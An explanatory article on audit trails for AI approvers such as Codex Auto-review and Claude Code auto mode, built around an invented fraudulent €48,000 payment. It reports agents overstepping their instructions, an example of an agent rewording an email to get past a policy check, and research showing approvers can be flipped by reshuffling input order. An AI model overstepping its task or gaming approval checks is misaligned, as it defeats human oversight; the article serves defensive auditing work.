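# Decision Logs and Audit Trails for Approvals Made by AI Systems

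## Approvals by AI systems and the records they leave

An approval is a decision that lets a proposed action go ahead. Organisations ask for one before a payment leaves the bank or before a programmer's change enters the shared code. For a long time, approvals came from either a person or a fixed rule, such as one that passes anything under €500. Language models now make some of these decisions. An *AI approver* is an AI system whose verdict allows or stops a proposed action. The action often comes from a second AI system, an *agent*, which is a model that works through a task by choosing one action after another, such as running a command or sending a message.

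A model on its own only takes in text and returns text. The program around it, called the *harness*, passes it inputs, carries out the actions specified in its output (*tool calls*) and usually writes the *log*, a running list of timestamped events. An *approval record* stores one decision, along with the proposed action, the material the approver received, the time and the policy in force. An *audit trail* is a time-ordered set of records that an organisation keeps so that someone who was not present can reconstruct and check what happened.

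Many logs fall short of being audit trails because engineers write them to debug their own software and leave out whatever debugging doesn't require. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, truncates tool-call arguments longer than 512 characters in its logs, according to the company's monitoring documentation. The missing text hardly matters for debugging, but it could matter a good deal to someone trying to establish what a long command did.

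The record of a decision also differs from an explanation of it. A record states what happened, for example that the approver received a particular text at 14:03 and returned "approve", while an explanation gives the cause, for example that the approver passed the payment because the invoice matched the order. The two are easy to confuse because many approvers return a *stated rationale* along with the verdict, and the harness stores both. The stored rationale establishes that the model produced those sentences at that moment. Storing them more carefully doesn't establish whether they describe what caused the verdict.

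OpenAI (2026) describes how its security team monitors its coding agent, Codex. It observes that ordinary security logs mostly record what happened, such as a process starting or a file changing, and leave defenders to work out why. Codex's logs also record the user's request, the approval decisions and the results of each tool call. This is an improvement, but the added records are still evidence from which the explanation has to be inferred. At OpenAI, a triage agent does this first, and then a person.

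### Two approvers in daily use

Codex works inside a *sandbox*, where the operating system limits what a program may write and whether it may reach the network. Codex must ask for approval to go beyond these limits, and the request goes to the user by default, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. A user or administrator can instead send eligible requests to Auto-review, a second agent that only judges whether the action should run.

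OpenAI's own figures for Auto-review come from Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*. In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside the company, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and needed no approval. The other 720 went to Auto-review, which approved 713 and denied 7. Codex found a safer route after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three. Manual approval would have interrupted users 720 times, which is the basis for OpenAI's claim that sessions stop for a person roughly 200 times less often with Auto-review. Auto-review approved 99.1% of real requests to leave the sandbox. By the end of April 2026, this mode accounted for most of the Codex desktop app's use within OpenAI, measured in tokens, the chunks of text that a model processes.

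Trębacz and colleagues measured the reviewer's 99.1% acceptance rate only on requests that users had approved, in a sample from March 2026. The figure therefore shows that Auto-review seldom refuses what a user would have approved, but not how it handles requests that a user would have refused. To test the reviewer on dangerous actions, the company relies largely on synthetic cases. The reviewer correctly denied 90.3% of the synthetic cases in which an agent oversteps its task, for instance by weakening a security setting or permanently deleting something.

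Claude Code used to ask its user before every file write and shell command. In auto mode, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, a *classifier* (a model that outputs a category, here allow or block) makes these decisions instead. Auto mode began as a research preview. Anthropic then made it the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August 2026, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), but large-business customers still had to opt in. An October update announced the same default for most Claude apps on those plans.

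Anthropic bases its argument for the change on how people respond to repeated permission prompts. By its count, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes, so they can evidently say no when they are paying attention. To compare people with the classifier, the company had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught it 143 times, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. People caught about 17% of the commands early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts.

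These are the company's numbers about its own product, and the testers worked in a study environment with nothing of their own at risk. An engineer guarding a production database might well check more carefully. Among real sessions that its safety pipeline had flagged, Anthropic found serious harm that the user hadn't asked for in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those under auto mode. But a model graded the sessions, and users who choose different modes may be doing different work.

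An earlier account, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, is less favorable. The classifier let through 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had overstepped its instructions, and it blocked 0.4% of harmless ones. The post concedes that switching to auto mode is arguably a step back for someone who reviews every action carefully. I take the two results together to suggest that the classifier is better than an inattentive human reviewer but may be worse than an attentive one.

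Companies also build their own approvers. According to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, an engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, had prototyped one before auto mode existed. It sent each pending action to a small model, approved the routine 90 percent of actions and passed anything sensitive to a person on Slack, a workplace chat service. The records that such an approver leaves depend on what its builder programmed it to log.

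The record matters more when approval rates are high. People notice a denial immediately because it changes the course of the work, but a wrong approval looks like the thousands of right ones in the log until someone discovers the damage. In the tester study, the classifier approved 116 of the dangerous commands.

### From request to execution

The sequence is much the same in both products, and each step can leave a trace.

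The agent proposes an action, and the harness checks it against fixed rules before any model reviews it. Codex runs everything the sandbox already permits without review. Claude Code allows file reads, searches and edits inside the project folder without review, and sends the classifier most other actions, including shell commands, web requests and calls to outside services. Many actions in a log will therefore correctly have no AI verdict. Claude Code gives each tool call an identifier, which lets a reader match the decision to its result.

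Codex's reviewer receives the exact request and a compact transcript of the session, then returns a decision and a rationale, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*. The Codex app lists the outcome as approved, denied, aborted or timed out, sometimes with a risk level and an assessment of how far the user had authorised the action. By default, Codex keeps the transcripts of these reviews in a folder under the user's home directory.

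Claude Code's classifier works in two stages. The first answers only yes or no, without reasoning, and is instructed to lean towards blocking. A second stage reasons at length about the same material only if the first flags the action. Most actions clear the first stage, so an investigator examining an action that ran will usually find no written reason for its approval. Denials do come with a written reason, which the harness returns to the agent so that it can try something safer.

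After an approval, the harness runs the action and can log the result. After a denial, the agent looks for another way to do the task. In both Claude Code and Codex, the harness stops the agent or asks the user after three denials in a row. If the reviewer times out or a connection drops before there is a verdict, neither product runs the action. Both record the failure separately from a denial, although a Claude Code check that fails partway can be logged as an ordinary block. A Codex user can also override a denial for one retry of that exact action. The retry is reviewed again with the user's consent as part of the input, so a single action may have a denial, an override and a second verdict on record. An investigator who finds only the second verdict would be misled about how the action was reviewed.

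Anthropic and OpenAI have both had to change their logs because entries didn't show whether a model had made the decision. In an older version of Anthropic's documentation, the log entry for a permission decision has a source field, and the value "config" covers everything the harness settled without asking the user. An approval under auto mode therefore looked the same as an approval by a fixed rule. Newer versions add a field for the classifier's verdict, but an entry still doesn't name the rule or setting behind a refusal. In March 2026, a code change to Codex by gabec-openai (2026), *Log automated reviewer approval sources distinctly*, gave AI approvals their own label, separate from those for users and configuration. A decision entry written before these changes doesn't show, on its own, whether a model or a setting allowed the action.

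### Asking the approver afterwards

When a clerk approves a bad payment, an investigator can question the clerk. The clerk may misremember or lie, but they made the decision and still remember some of the circumstances, such as a phone call, a doubt, or a rush before lunch.

An AI approver can't later recall why it approved something. Each review by Codex's Auto-review is a separate model call that leaves the model unchanged, so only what the harness stored persists. If an investigator asks the same model a week later why it approved a payment, the model composes its answer from the question and any documents supplied with it. The answer may be correct, but it is an interpretation of the file that any reader could offer, and if the file lacks detail, the model may fill the gaps with something plausible.

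A harness can give the approver a kind of memory by including earlier verdicts in its input, but that memory is only as good as the log. Claude Code's first stage gives one-word verdicts without writing down reasons, so no one can recover the reasons later. When each verdict is issued, the record has to include whatever an investigator will need.

### The €48,000 payment

Suppose a company lets an agent prepare its supplier payments, and an AI approver checks each one before the harness sends it to the bank. One morning the bank details of a long-standing supplier change in the company's accounting system. That afternoon the agent proposes to pay the supplier's invoice for €48,000 into the new account. The approver passes it, and the bank sends the money. Two weeks later the supplier asks why it hasn't been paid, and the company discovers that the new account belongs to a fraudster.

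Several different failures could have caused this loss. The harness may never have told the approver that the details had changed, in which case a careful reviewer might have passed the payment too. The approver may have seen the change, had a policy requiring a phone call to the supplier first, and passed the payment anyway. The policy may not have covered changed details, in which case the people who wrote it bear some responsibility. A standing rule for known suppliers may have let the payment through without any model looking at it. The approver may even have passed a payment to the old account, which something then altered before execution. Such a change is plausible because Anthropic notes that the arguments logged with a decision can differ from those logged with the result, since a permission decision may rewrite them.

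An investigator would want to know:

- What exactly did the agent propose, down to the account number, and is that what the bank received?
- Did a model, a person or a fixed rule pass it?
- What did the approver receive, and did that include the morning's change?
- Which model gave the verdict, and under which policy?
- Did it state reasons at the time, and do they touch on the new account?
- Who changed the bank details, and how long before the approval?
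- Has anyone altered, added or removed entries since?
- Which other payments went to that account, or passed in the same way?

Suppose the company had built its agent on Claude Code, connected its payment software as an outside tool and exported the log without switching on the optional detail. The decision entry would give a time, an acceptance and the classifier's "allow". Instead of the tool's name, it would have "mcp_tool", the generic label Claude Code writes for any outside tool that a user connects in the standard way, so nobody could tell from the entry that the action was a payment.

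## What an approval record must contain

The investigator's questions about the €48,000 payment correspond closely to the fields an approval record needs. The table below is an invented record of that payment, which the company could have kept if it had planned for an investigation. It assumes one possible explanation, that the approver received the changed bank details and approved the payment even though its policy required a phone call to the supplier first.

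| Field | Entry for the payment | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiers | Action 0117, approval 8841 | Which entries belong together? |
| Proposed action | Pay €48,000.00 to Harlow Castings, account NL91 ABNA 0417 1643 00, for invoice 2291 | What exactly did the agent propose? |
| Hash of the proposed action | 9f2c…41ab | Is this the action that later ran? |
| Requester | Payments agent 3.2, working for an accounts clerk, user ac-12 | Who asked? |
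| Authority | Mandate for supplier invoices up to €50,000, from the finance director | On whose authority? |
| Input | Full copy of what the approver received, including the supplier's file with the new account, which user ap-07 entered at 09:12 that day | What did the approver have to go on? |
| Approver | AI model, with its exact version and settings | Did a model, a person or a fixed rule decide? |
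| Policy | Supplier payments, version 14, with its full text | Which rules applied? |
| Phone call to supplier | None | Did anyone make the check that the policy requires? |
| Verdict | Approve, for one use, until 14:08:01 | What was the decision, and how long did it hold? |
| Stated rationale | "Invoice matches order 1730. Amount is within the mandate." | What reasons did the approver give at the time? |
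| Times (UTC) | Request 14:02:57.310, verdict 14:03:01.842, execution 14:03:02.115 | What came first? |
| Executed action | Same arguments, same hash, accepted by the bank | What did the bank receive? |
| Writer | Payment gateway, which alone holds the bank credentials | Who wrote this, and could the payment have gone around them? |

An investigator with this record can rule out most other explanations in a few minutes. The harness passed on the morning's change, the bank received the account number that the approver had approved, and version 14 of the policy covered the case. The remaining explanation is that the model had both the fact and the rule in its input and still returned "approve". The record doesn't show why. The stated rationale omits the new account, but that is at most a hint.

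The need for some of these fields becomes clear only when something goes wrong. "Supplier payment, €48,000" accurately summarizes the proposed action but omits the one detail that mattered, so the record needs the action's exact arguments. The policy field holds the text as well as the version number because someone may edit the policy after the fraud is discovered. The input field must hold everything that reached the model and could have changed its decision, including text the user never saw.

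Requester and authority are separate fields because an agent can ask for a payment but can't be the source of the permission to make it. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) describes this as a chain of principals. A person starts the task, an orchestrating agent acts for that person, further agents act for the orchestrator, and a tool executes the action. Software outside the model works out what each link may do, and no link can do more than the one before it. If the company's record kept only the last agent in the chain, it would omit the clerk and the finance director. However, Muruaga's checks cover kinds of action, such as transfers, and leave the individual arguments to other controls, so a payment with a valid chain of authority could still have carried the fraudster's account number.

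### Refusals, expiries and unused approvals

Most logging software writes an entry when an action occurs, so a payment that is approved but never sent leaves no entry. *Signed Decision Records for Agent Authorization* (B, 2026), a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops the internet's technical standards, proposes writing the entry when the approver decides. Refusals, expired approvals and unused approvals would then all leave a record, even though no action follows.

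Unused approvals matter because the agent, or someone who has taken control of it, could still use them later. Refusals matter because they are the main evidence that the approver ever stopped anything. B would require refusals to be signed and protected in the same way as approvals, and observes that few systems keep refusals and almost none sign them.

A recorded refusal doesn't prove that the money wasn't sent unless the payment had no other route to the bank. B's draft therefore distinguishes two arrangements. In a *fail-closed* arrangement, the component that decides also controls execution, so a payment it refuses can't reach the bank. In an *advisory* arrangement, the payment system can proceed regardless, so the refusal is evidence only of a recommendation. The last row of the sample record is there to establish whether the refusal could block the payment.

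An approval also needs an expiry time, and the record should give the rule that set it. An auditor can't tell from "until 14:08:01" alone whether the deadline is sensible. If the rule is that an approval lasts ten times the gateway's usual 30-second response time, the auditor can check both the rule and the arithmetic, and can see that nobody chose the deadline afterwards to excuse a late payment. A deadline that is too short can cut off long-running work, and each cut-off would look like a violation in the audit trail. B cites measurements reported on a mailing list in which a short deadline cut off about three quarters of such work, but the draft gives no details for checking the figure.

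The same draft has a general rule that an entry should be written at the start of any state that may last a long time, such as "approved, waiting to run" or "passed to a person for a decision", rather than at the end. If the company wrote an entry only when a person had answered, an unanswered question would leave no record. With an entry at the start, the absence of a later one means that a named party claims the wait is still going on, but it doesn't establish that anyone is working on the answer.

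### Rules that the record can't decide

A company can judge whether its approval records have enough fields by checking whether an auditor could use them to state five things: the action, its context, whether it complied with a given rule, who was responsible, and how far the evidence can be trusted. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) derives one requirement from each of these and calls the requirements the dimensions of auditability.

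*Action recoverability* is whether someone can reconstruct each relevant action from the record. It has two measures, coverage and *record fidelity*, because a log can mention every action without describing any of them. Suppose that reconstructing a payment takes five fields: the tool, amount, currency, account and time. The default log from the €48,000 case has an entry for every payment, so its coverage is 100%. But the entries include only one of the five fields, the time, so its record fidelity is 20%.

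*Lifecycle coverage* concerns the steps around the action, such as retries, approvals and handovers. In the paper's example, an agent queries customer records and then sends an email. The log records both actions but omits the first version of the email, which a policy check blocked, and a person's approval of the modified version. Without those steps, an auditor can't tell an ordinary email from one that the agent reworded to get past the check. The paper measures both the share of phases that the log covers and the amount of missing activity, since a log that covers nine phases out of ten may be missing one step or a thousand.

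*Responsibility attribution* is the share of actions whose records contain the full chain from the tool back to the person who started the task. *Evidence integrity* is a four-level scale: records that anyone can edit unnoticed, append-only records, hash-linked records, and signed records that an outsider can verify without relying on the original system.

The remaining dimension, *policy checkability*, produces the paper's most useful result. It concerns rules that a program can check, such as "this tool requires prior approval by the user". Checking a record against such a rule has three possible outcomes: the system complied, it violated the rule, or the case is *undecidable* because the surviving record can't show which. The case is undecidable if even one field that the rule needs is missing from every step that could bear on the rule, however many other events the company logged.

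For example, version 14 of the payments policy requires a phone call to the supplier before the first payment to a changed account. To check this, an auditor needs at least the date of the change, the date of the payment, and an entry for the call. If the company's software has no field for phone calls, the audit trail can't show, for any payment to a changed account, whether the company followed the rule, however detailed the other entries are. An investigator might find the call on a phone bill, but that evidence is outside the audit trail and may no longer exist. If the company had included a field for calls when it designed the record, it could have checked every later payment.

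The value "None" in the sample record also matters, because a blank could mean that nobody called or that the software had nowhere to note a call. Nian and colleagues have the same problem with phases. Their coverage measure can't distinguish a step that never occurred from one that nobody recorded, and they leave this unresolved. Requiring an explicit "none" solves the problem for single fields with almost no extra work, provided the software writes "none" only after checking.

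The paper says its proposition is not deep, and it does follow almost directly from the definition of a decidable rule. That definition is a little too strict. For example, a rule might require both a phone call and a second signature. If the record has no field for calls but states that nobody signed, the company broke the rule whether or not anyone made the call. The paper's definition still treats the case as undecidable because a required field is missing. The proposition is safest when applied only to fields that affect the answer.

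It also covers only rules that a program can check. "Don't pay a supplier whose change of details looks suspicious" requires judgment, and no list of fields will change that. For rules a program can check, a company can go through its policy, write down what an auditor would need to check each rule, and compare the result with what its software stores. The authors compared existing work against their five dimensions and found nothing that covered all of them. Integrity and lifecycle coverage were the most neglected. They offer no formal proof that five dimensions are enough.

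### Timestamps

An approval record needs at least three timestamps. The request time shows what the approver could have known. For example, a change to a supplier's file at 14:30 can't be held against a verdict given at 14:03. The verdict time determines which policy and model version applied. The execution time shows whether a payment went out after the approval was given and before it expired.

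These times often come from different computers, whose clocks drift. Investigators of stock trading have to put events from many firms in sequence, so FINRA, which regulates American brokers, requires under its Rule 6820 that the clocks behind electronic order records stay within 50 milliseconds of the atomic clock at the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Clocks used only for manual orders may be off by up to one second.

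The clock tolerance determines which events a reader can put in order. Two clocks that are each within 50 milliseconds of the reference can differ from each other by up to 100. In the sample record, the verdict and the execution are 273 milliseconds apart, so under the 50-millisecond limit the verdict came first even if two machines recorded the times. Under the one-second limit, the clocks could differ by up to two seconds, and the same timestamps would not show which event came first.

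*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), another IETF draft, requires every timestamp to include its offset from UTC and recommends millisecond precision. It also recommends synchronising clocks over the network, watching for drift and comparing the times with those of outside systems. But it sets no maximum clock error, and millisecond precision doesn't help much if the clock is three seconds wrong. A company that follows the draft should set its own limit and log the measured drift, so that investigators don't have to guess it later.

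### Writing the record before the action

Whether the harness logs an approval before or after acting on it matters as much as the entry's timestamp. If it sends a payment first and crashes before logging it, the money is gone and the log has no record of it. If it logs the approval first, a crash between the two steps leaves an approval with no outcome, so anyone reading the log knows to check with the bank.

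Writing the record before the action can also provide evidence that the action had to pass a check first. The earlier version of Sharif's draft had no timing requirement, so a log written entirely after the fact could conform without providing that evidence. The August 2026 version adds a field stating whether the software wrote the record before, during or after the action. The software must record refusals and referrals to a person before the action. For systems that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk, the same rule applies to any action that moves money or changes something outside the system. Each such action gets two records, one for the authorisation and one for the result, and the second should give the identifier of the first.

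Muruaga goes further and has the system refuse to execute any action until the surrounding infrastructure has recorded evidence of it. A full disk or a failed logging service therefore stops the work. That seems acceptable for a €48,000 payment, but a company whose coding agent runs thousands of harmless commands a day might decide differently for those commands.

Speed is a weaker objection. Nian and colleagues report on Aegis, a program that two of them helped to build, which intercepts each tool call, checks it against policy and writes a signed record. Over 1,000 consecutive calls, it added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, and 23.1 milliseconds at the 99th percentile. These delays are far shorter than the one to thirty seconds a language model typically takes to answer, though the test is weak evidence of how the system would perform under heavy load.

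The timing field's weakness is that the software fills it in itself. Sharif's draft treats a false "before" as a violation of the format, but nothing in the field would show that the entry was false.

### Tying the approval to one action

An approval for "the Harlow Castings invoice" is an approval for whatever that phrase refers to when the payment runs. To tie a verdict to a single action, the software can use a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the data changes:

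1. The harness fills in every argument of the proposed payment and writes them out in a fixed format.
2. It computes the hash of that text and gives the approver the same text to judge.
3. The approval record stores the hash with the verdict and with a random, single-use code.
4. Immediately before sending, the payment gateway computes the hash of what it is about to send. It compares the two hashes and checks that nobody has used the code and that the approval hasn't expired.
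5. If everything matches, the gateway sends the payment and marks the code as used. Otherwise it refuses, and records that too.

Without the comparison in step 4, an attacker could replace the account number after the verdict. The gateway would find a valid approval for invoice 2291 and pay. The audit trail would contain a genuine approval from a working approver for a payment that the approver never saw, and an investigator would probably blame the wrong component.

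The fixed format matters because "48000" and "48000.00" are the same amount but have different hashes. A gateway that formats numbers differently from the harness would refuse legitimate payments until someone disabled the check. Sharif's draft requires a published scheme for writing data in one canonical way when computing the hashes that link one record to the next. However, its definition of the hash for a tool's arguments mentions only "the serialized parameters", so this kind of mismatch could still occur there.

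Hashing also fails without warning if the arguments are references. Suppose the agent proposes "pay supplier 118 for invoice 2291" and the payment system looks up the account number when it sends the money. If a fraudster changes the account number between verdict and execution, the hashes still match and the money goes to the fraudster. Code changes have the same problem, since an approval that names a branch rather than one fixed version also covers anything a programmer adds to the branch later. Step 1 therefore has to come before everything else, with the real account number in place of the reference.

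The hash also can't replace a tool's arguments in the record. Sharif's draft forbids storing raw inputs and outputs, for privacy, and keeps the arguments only as a hash. Anyone who needs the original data must hold it in a separate system linked to the trail. An investigator with only the hash could test whether a suspected account number matches, but couldn't read the number from the record. By the reasoning of Nian and colleagues, the investigator then can't determine from the trail alone whether any rule about amounts or accounts was followed. If the separate system loses the data, investigators can't tell whether the payment was over the limit, even if the trail is intact.

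Matching hashes show that the approval and the bank's confirmation contain the same payment, but not that the approval came first. Somebody could have written it that evening to cover a payment already made. B describes this as the difference between *correspondence* and *precedence*. The single-use code establishes precedence without relying on anyone's clock. The approver's software generates an unpredictable code at the moment of the verdict, so an action that contains it must have come later. In the €48,000 case, the gateway could put the code in the transfer's reference line, so that it would also appear on the bank's statement. The code has to be single-use, or one approval could cover any number of payments. It also has to expire, because it proves the order of events but not how much time passed. Where a system has neither such a code nor independent timestamps on both sides, B's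 draft requires a note in the record that it offers correspondence only.

### The draft standards

No settled standard requires a company to keep all these fields, although several are being prepared. The two most official are ISO/IEC 24970, which gives the international technical description of logging for AI systems, and the European draft prEN 18229-1, which connects that description to the AI Act (Smith, *Two standards, one architecture*, 2026). National bodies voted on a draft of ISO/IEC 24970 between November 2025 and February 2026 (ISO/IEC, *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, 2025, cover). By June 2026 the ISO catalogue listed it as "under publication", with up to seven weeks of production left.

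The European text is further behind. The standards body CEN opened the public enquiry on prEN 18229-1, *AI trustworthiness framework*, on 28 May 2026, and publication is forecast for 30 May 2027. A positive enquiry could shorten the process, because AI standards under CEN-CENELEC's exceptional procedure can then skip the formal vote, leaving comments from the enquiry for the next version (*Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025).

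Both IETF texts are individual submissions from August 2026. Anyone may file such a submission, and it lapses after six months. B offers the decision-record draft as input to a proposed working group on auditing.

| Text | Latest known status | What it requires of a record |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 24970 | In final production, June 2026 | A general information model for events in AI systems, for use with risk management |
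| CEN, prEN 18229-1 | Public enquiry since 28 May 2026 | Events that the provider selects through risk analysis, with extra requirements for remote biometric identification |
| Sharif | Individual draft, expires 19 February 2027 | Time, agent and version, session, type and details of the action, outcome, trust level, timing relative to the action, link to the previous record |
| B | Individual draft, expires 14 February 2027 | A signed record for every approval and refusal, stating what the signature covers, what proves the order of events, whether the writer also enforces, and where any deadline comes from |

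Compared with the sample record, Sharif's format comes closest to a field list, but it makes the model's identifier, the policy reference and the hash of the input optional. A conforming record of the €48,000 payment could therefore omit which model approved it and under which rules. None of the format's five outcomes (success, failure, timeout, denied and escalated) covers an approval that expired unused. The European draft can cover that case because its definition of an event includes an expected change that doesn't occur. Readers should check the compliance claims in Sharif's draft against the standards themselves, because it describes ISO/IEC 24970 as a standard for lifecycle processes and prEN 18229-1 as one for transparency, when both are about logging.

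The European draft has a different purpose from an approval record. It defines traceability as the ability to reconstruct from the logs how a system was functioning, well enough to verify that it matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. A log could meet that test without showing why a particular payment went through. Under the draft, the choice of events to log also depends on hazards, and damage to property counts as harm only when it can lead to injury or interfere with fundamental rights. By that definition, a company that loses €48,000 to a fraudster has suffered no harm, so it can't rely on the standard to make its supplier log such a payment properly.

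OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, lists ten categories of risk for AI agents. Nian and colleagues use those categories to sort 617 security findings from six open-source agent projects. In 64% of the findings, a tool accepted input from the model without checking it. Such a tool can do something other than what its name in the log suggests, so the findings are relevant to the field for the executed action, although they don't measure the quality of the projects' logs.

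## What counts as the complete input to a language-model approval

The sample record of the €48,000 payment includes a full copy of what the approver received. Producing that copy is difficult because no single program handles all of it. The clerk's screen may show an invoice, an amount and a supplier's name, but the model receives a long sequence of tokens assembled by several programs, some of which belong to another company.

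An item belongs to the *complete input*, and so in the record, if it reached the model and changing it could change the verdict. This includes the order in which the harness listed the supporting documents, but not the colour of the clerk's screen.

### From the clerk's screen to the model's tokens

Suppose the clerk types "pay this week's invoices from regular suppliers", and the payments agent proposes to pay Harlow Castings. To get a verdict, the harness builds a new request for the approver. It starts with the *system prompt*, the standing instructions that the company's developers wrote, and inserts the payments policy. It then adds the proposed payment, part of the conversation and any documents that a search of the company's files returned. The request may include the clerk's exact sentence or a summary in its place.

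The request then goes to the model's provider, whose software may add its own text. A *chat template* joins the separate messages into one text, with markers that show where each message begins and who wrote it. Software then splits this text into tokens.

| Item | What can happen on the way | What to store |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The harness inserts the policy and settings | The final text |
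| Chat template | It adds markers and fixes the order of the parts | The template's version, or the tokens themselves |
| Tool definitions | The harness lists the tools the approver may use | Their text, in order |
| Retrieved documents | A length limit cuts some passages | The passages as sent, plus the search |
| Tool results | The harness shortens or removes them | Each result as sent |
| Memory | The harness adds notes from earlier sessions | The notes |
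| Images | Software shrinks a scanned invoice, and a digit blurs | The resized image |
| Conversation history | The harness drops or summarises old messages | The shortened version |
| Provider's text | The provider adds a date or default instructions | Whatever the company knows of it, and a note that there may be more |
| Sampling settings | The provider fills in defaults for *temperature* (how randomly the model picks tokens) and similar values | Every value, including defaults |

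*AI-Driven Scientific Computing Workflows* (2026), a review of software that runs scientific computations, has a similar list for decisions in which a model chooses the next step. The list includes the exact input, the inference parameters and the preprocessing state, which would cover the shrunken invoice.

A harness can capture most of these items by saving the request immediately before sending it. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) explains that this isn't always enough, because the text an agent receives comes from the task, the harness and the provider, and can be hard to reconstruct when the boundaries between them blur.

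### Text that the provider adds

In *GPT-5 has a hidden system prompt*, the software developer Willison (2025) describes asking GPT-5 for the current date through OpenAI's API without supplying it. The model gave the right date, and did so again after he added a system prompt telling it to speak French. The date must have come from text he hadn't written.

Text that a model provider adds to the prompt can conflict with instructions from the company using the model. In *OpenAI injecting a date into the prompt breaks evaluations*, a 2026 thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer told four models to treat 6 February 2026 as the current date. GPT-5.2 and two Gemini models returned that date. GPT-5 mini returned 12 February, with a note that it was following the system message over the developer's instruction. A reply in the thread quotes other text that OpenAI supposedly adds, including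 instructions to be concise and to engage warmly, but gives no source for it.

According to Anthropic's *Token counting*, a request's token count may include tokens that the company adds for "system optimizations" and doesn't bill for. A 2024 version of Anthropic's *Tool use pricing and tokens* describes a system prompt that the company added whenever a request included tools. For Claude 3 Opus, this prompt was 395 tokens long.

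The company's copy can also be missing documents that the model received. If the approver uses OpenAI's own file search, OpenAI returns the passages it found only when the harness requests them through the "include" setting. Otherwise, the harness gets the verdict without the passages.

A company can't store text that a model provider adds to its request without sharing it. It can store the request as it left the harness, with the provider, the model and the time, and state that the provider may have added something. A company that runs the model on its own machines can store exactly what the model processed. For example, anyone can download OpenAI's gpt-oss models, and OpenAI publishes the software that combines the messages, tool definitions, start date and reasoning effort into tokens for them.

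### How small a change can alter a verdict

The complete input includes formatting, even when it looks unimportant. Bounite and Iklassov (2026), in *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations*, tested whether formatting matters to models that authorise actions. They took 98 proposed tool calls from a benchmark's conversations and put each into a packet with the policy and the conversation. The packets were in JSON, a structured text format, and the order of their parts carried no information. Seven models had to allow each call, block it or refer it to the user. The researchers presented every packet in its standard order and in six to ten random orders, with the same content.

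Gemini 3.8 Flash was the most stable model, with conflicting decisions on 7 of the 98 calls. The other six models had conflicting decisions on 17% to 91% of the calls. Testing more orderings makes a conflict more likely, but the effect remains when only two are compared at a time. Across pairs of random orderings, those six models' decisions differed 7–47% of the time, compared with at most 2.8% for identical packets.

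Of the calls that these six models didn't allow in the standard order, they allowed 71–86% in at least one random order. Whoever submits a request usually chooses the order, so a dishonest requester could keep reshuffling the evidence until the approver allows the payment. The proposed remedy is to ask the model about three orders that the requester can't predict and accept a verdict only if the answers agree. This cut contradictory decisions from 3–47% of calls to 0–2%, but left 5–65% of calls without a decision. A company that adopts the remedy has to store three inputs and three answers for each verdict.

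Another of their experiments helps in deciding what to record when several things might have affected the outcome. In a benchmark that tests agents against attacks, they varied the *hash seed*, a random value that Python draws when a program starts. Changing it altered whether the attack succeeded in up to 17% of an agent's cases, but only by changing the order in which the agent's tools were listed. The outcome never differed in the 5,439 comparisons where two seeds produced the same order, but it differed in 1,313 of the 15,331 where the orders were different. A record that keeps the tool list in its original order therefore doesn't need the seed.

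Most studies of changed wording test models that grade answers, so they are less direct evidence about payments. *JudgeSense* (2026) tested 25 models on 880 items, using two instructions that asked for the same thing in different words. Because models can vary even on identical input, it compared the results with each model's agreement with itself on an unchanged prompt. Rewording reduced agreement on all four tasks, and on two of them the loss exceeded the study's threshold for a meaningful effect.

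*Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026) had GPT-4.1 compare two models' answers to 500 prompts under eight versions of the instructions. A version that asked for no reasoning and dropped several other instructions changed outcomes on 28.2 percentage points more prompts than rerunning the same instructions did. A version whose criteria put accuracy first changed outcomes on 6.7 points more prompts than reruns did, but the overall score barely moved. A company that rewords its payments policy and then checks only the approval rate could miss a similar change in which payments are approved.

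Some changes have less effect. In *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026), a Qwen model kept its verdict on 92% of 300 conversations after the researchers changed the output format and asked for the reasons first. The paper attributes the 24 changed verdicts to ambiguous conversations. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that two equivalent prompts produced different majority verdicts in 5 of 20 cases, but 20 cases are too few to give a reliable rate.

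These results show that it is unsafe to leave something out because it looks unimportant, so the practical rule is to store the whole assembled request in its original order. They don't predict how a particular edit would change the decision of a particular company's approver.

### Changing sources and missing documents

A single copy of the request works when the input is fixed text that exists before the review starts. Sometimes it isn't.

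If the model checks a supplier's website, it receives the page as it stood at that moment, often without formatting and with the end cut off. A month later, the same address may show different content. The record should include the text the model received, because a full archive of the page may include content the model never received.

The input can also grow during the review. The reviewing agent in Codex can run read-only checks to gather missing context, although OpenAI describes this as rare. A copy of the input made at the start of the review would lack the results of those checks, so the harness has to log each result as it arrives. *K-Dense BYOK* (2026) describes an open-source research assistant that offers a partial example of such logging. Its log has a line for every action, with a fingerprint of each file in the working folder that the action read or wrote. When a tool names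 its file, the log labels the link between the action and the file "observed". A command that runs a script is harder to log this way because the script may open files that the command doesn't name.

The complete input includes any current date in the prompt, which changes even when nobody edits the prompt. If a policy requires a phone call for bank details that changed within the last 30 days, a wrong date in the prompt could let a payment through without the call on day 29. The record's timestamp isn't a full substitute for the prompt's date, which may come from another time zone or from the provider.

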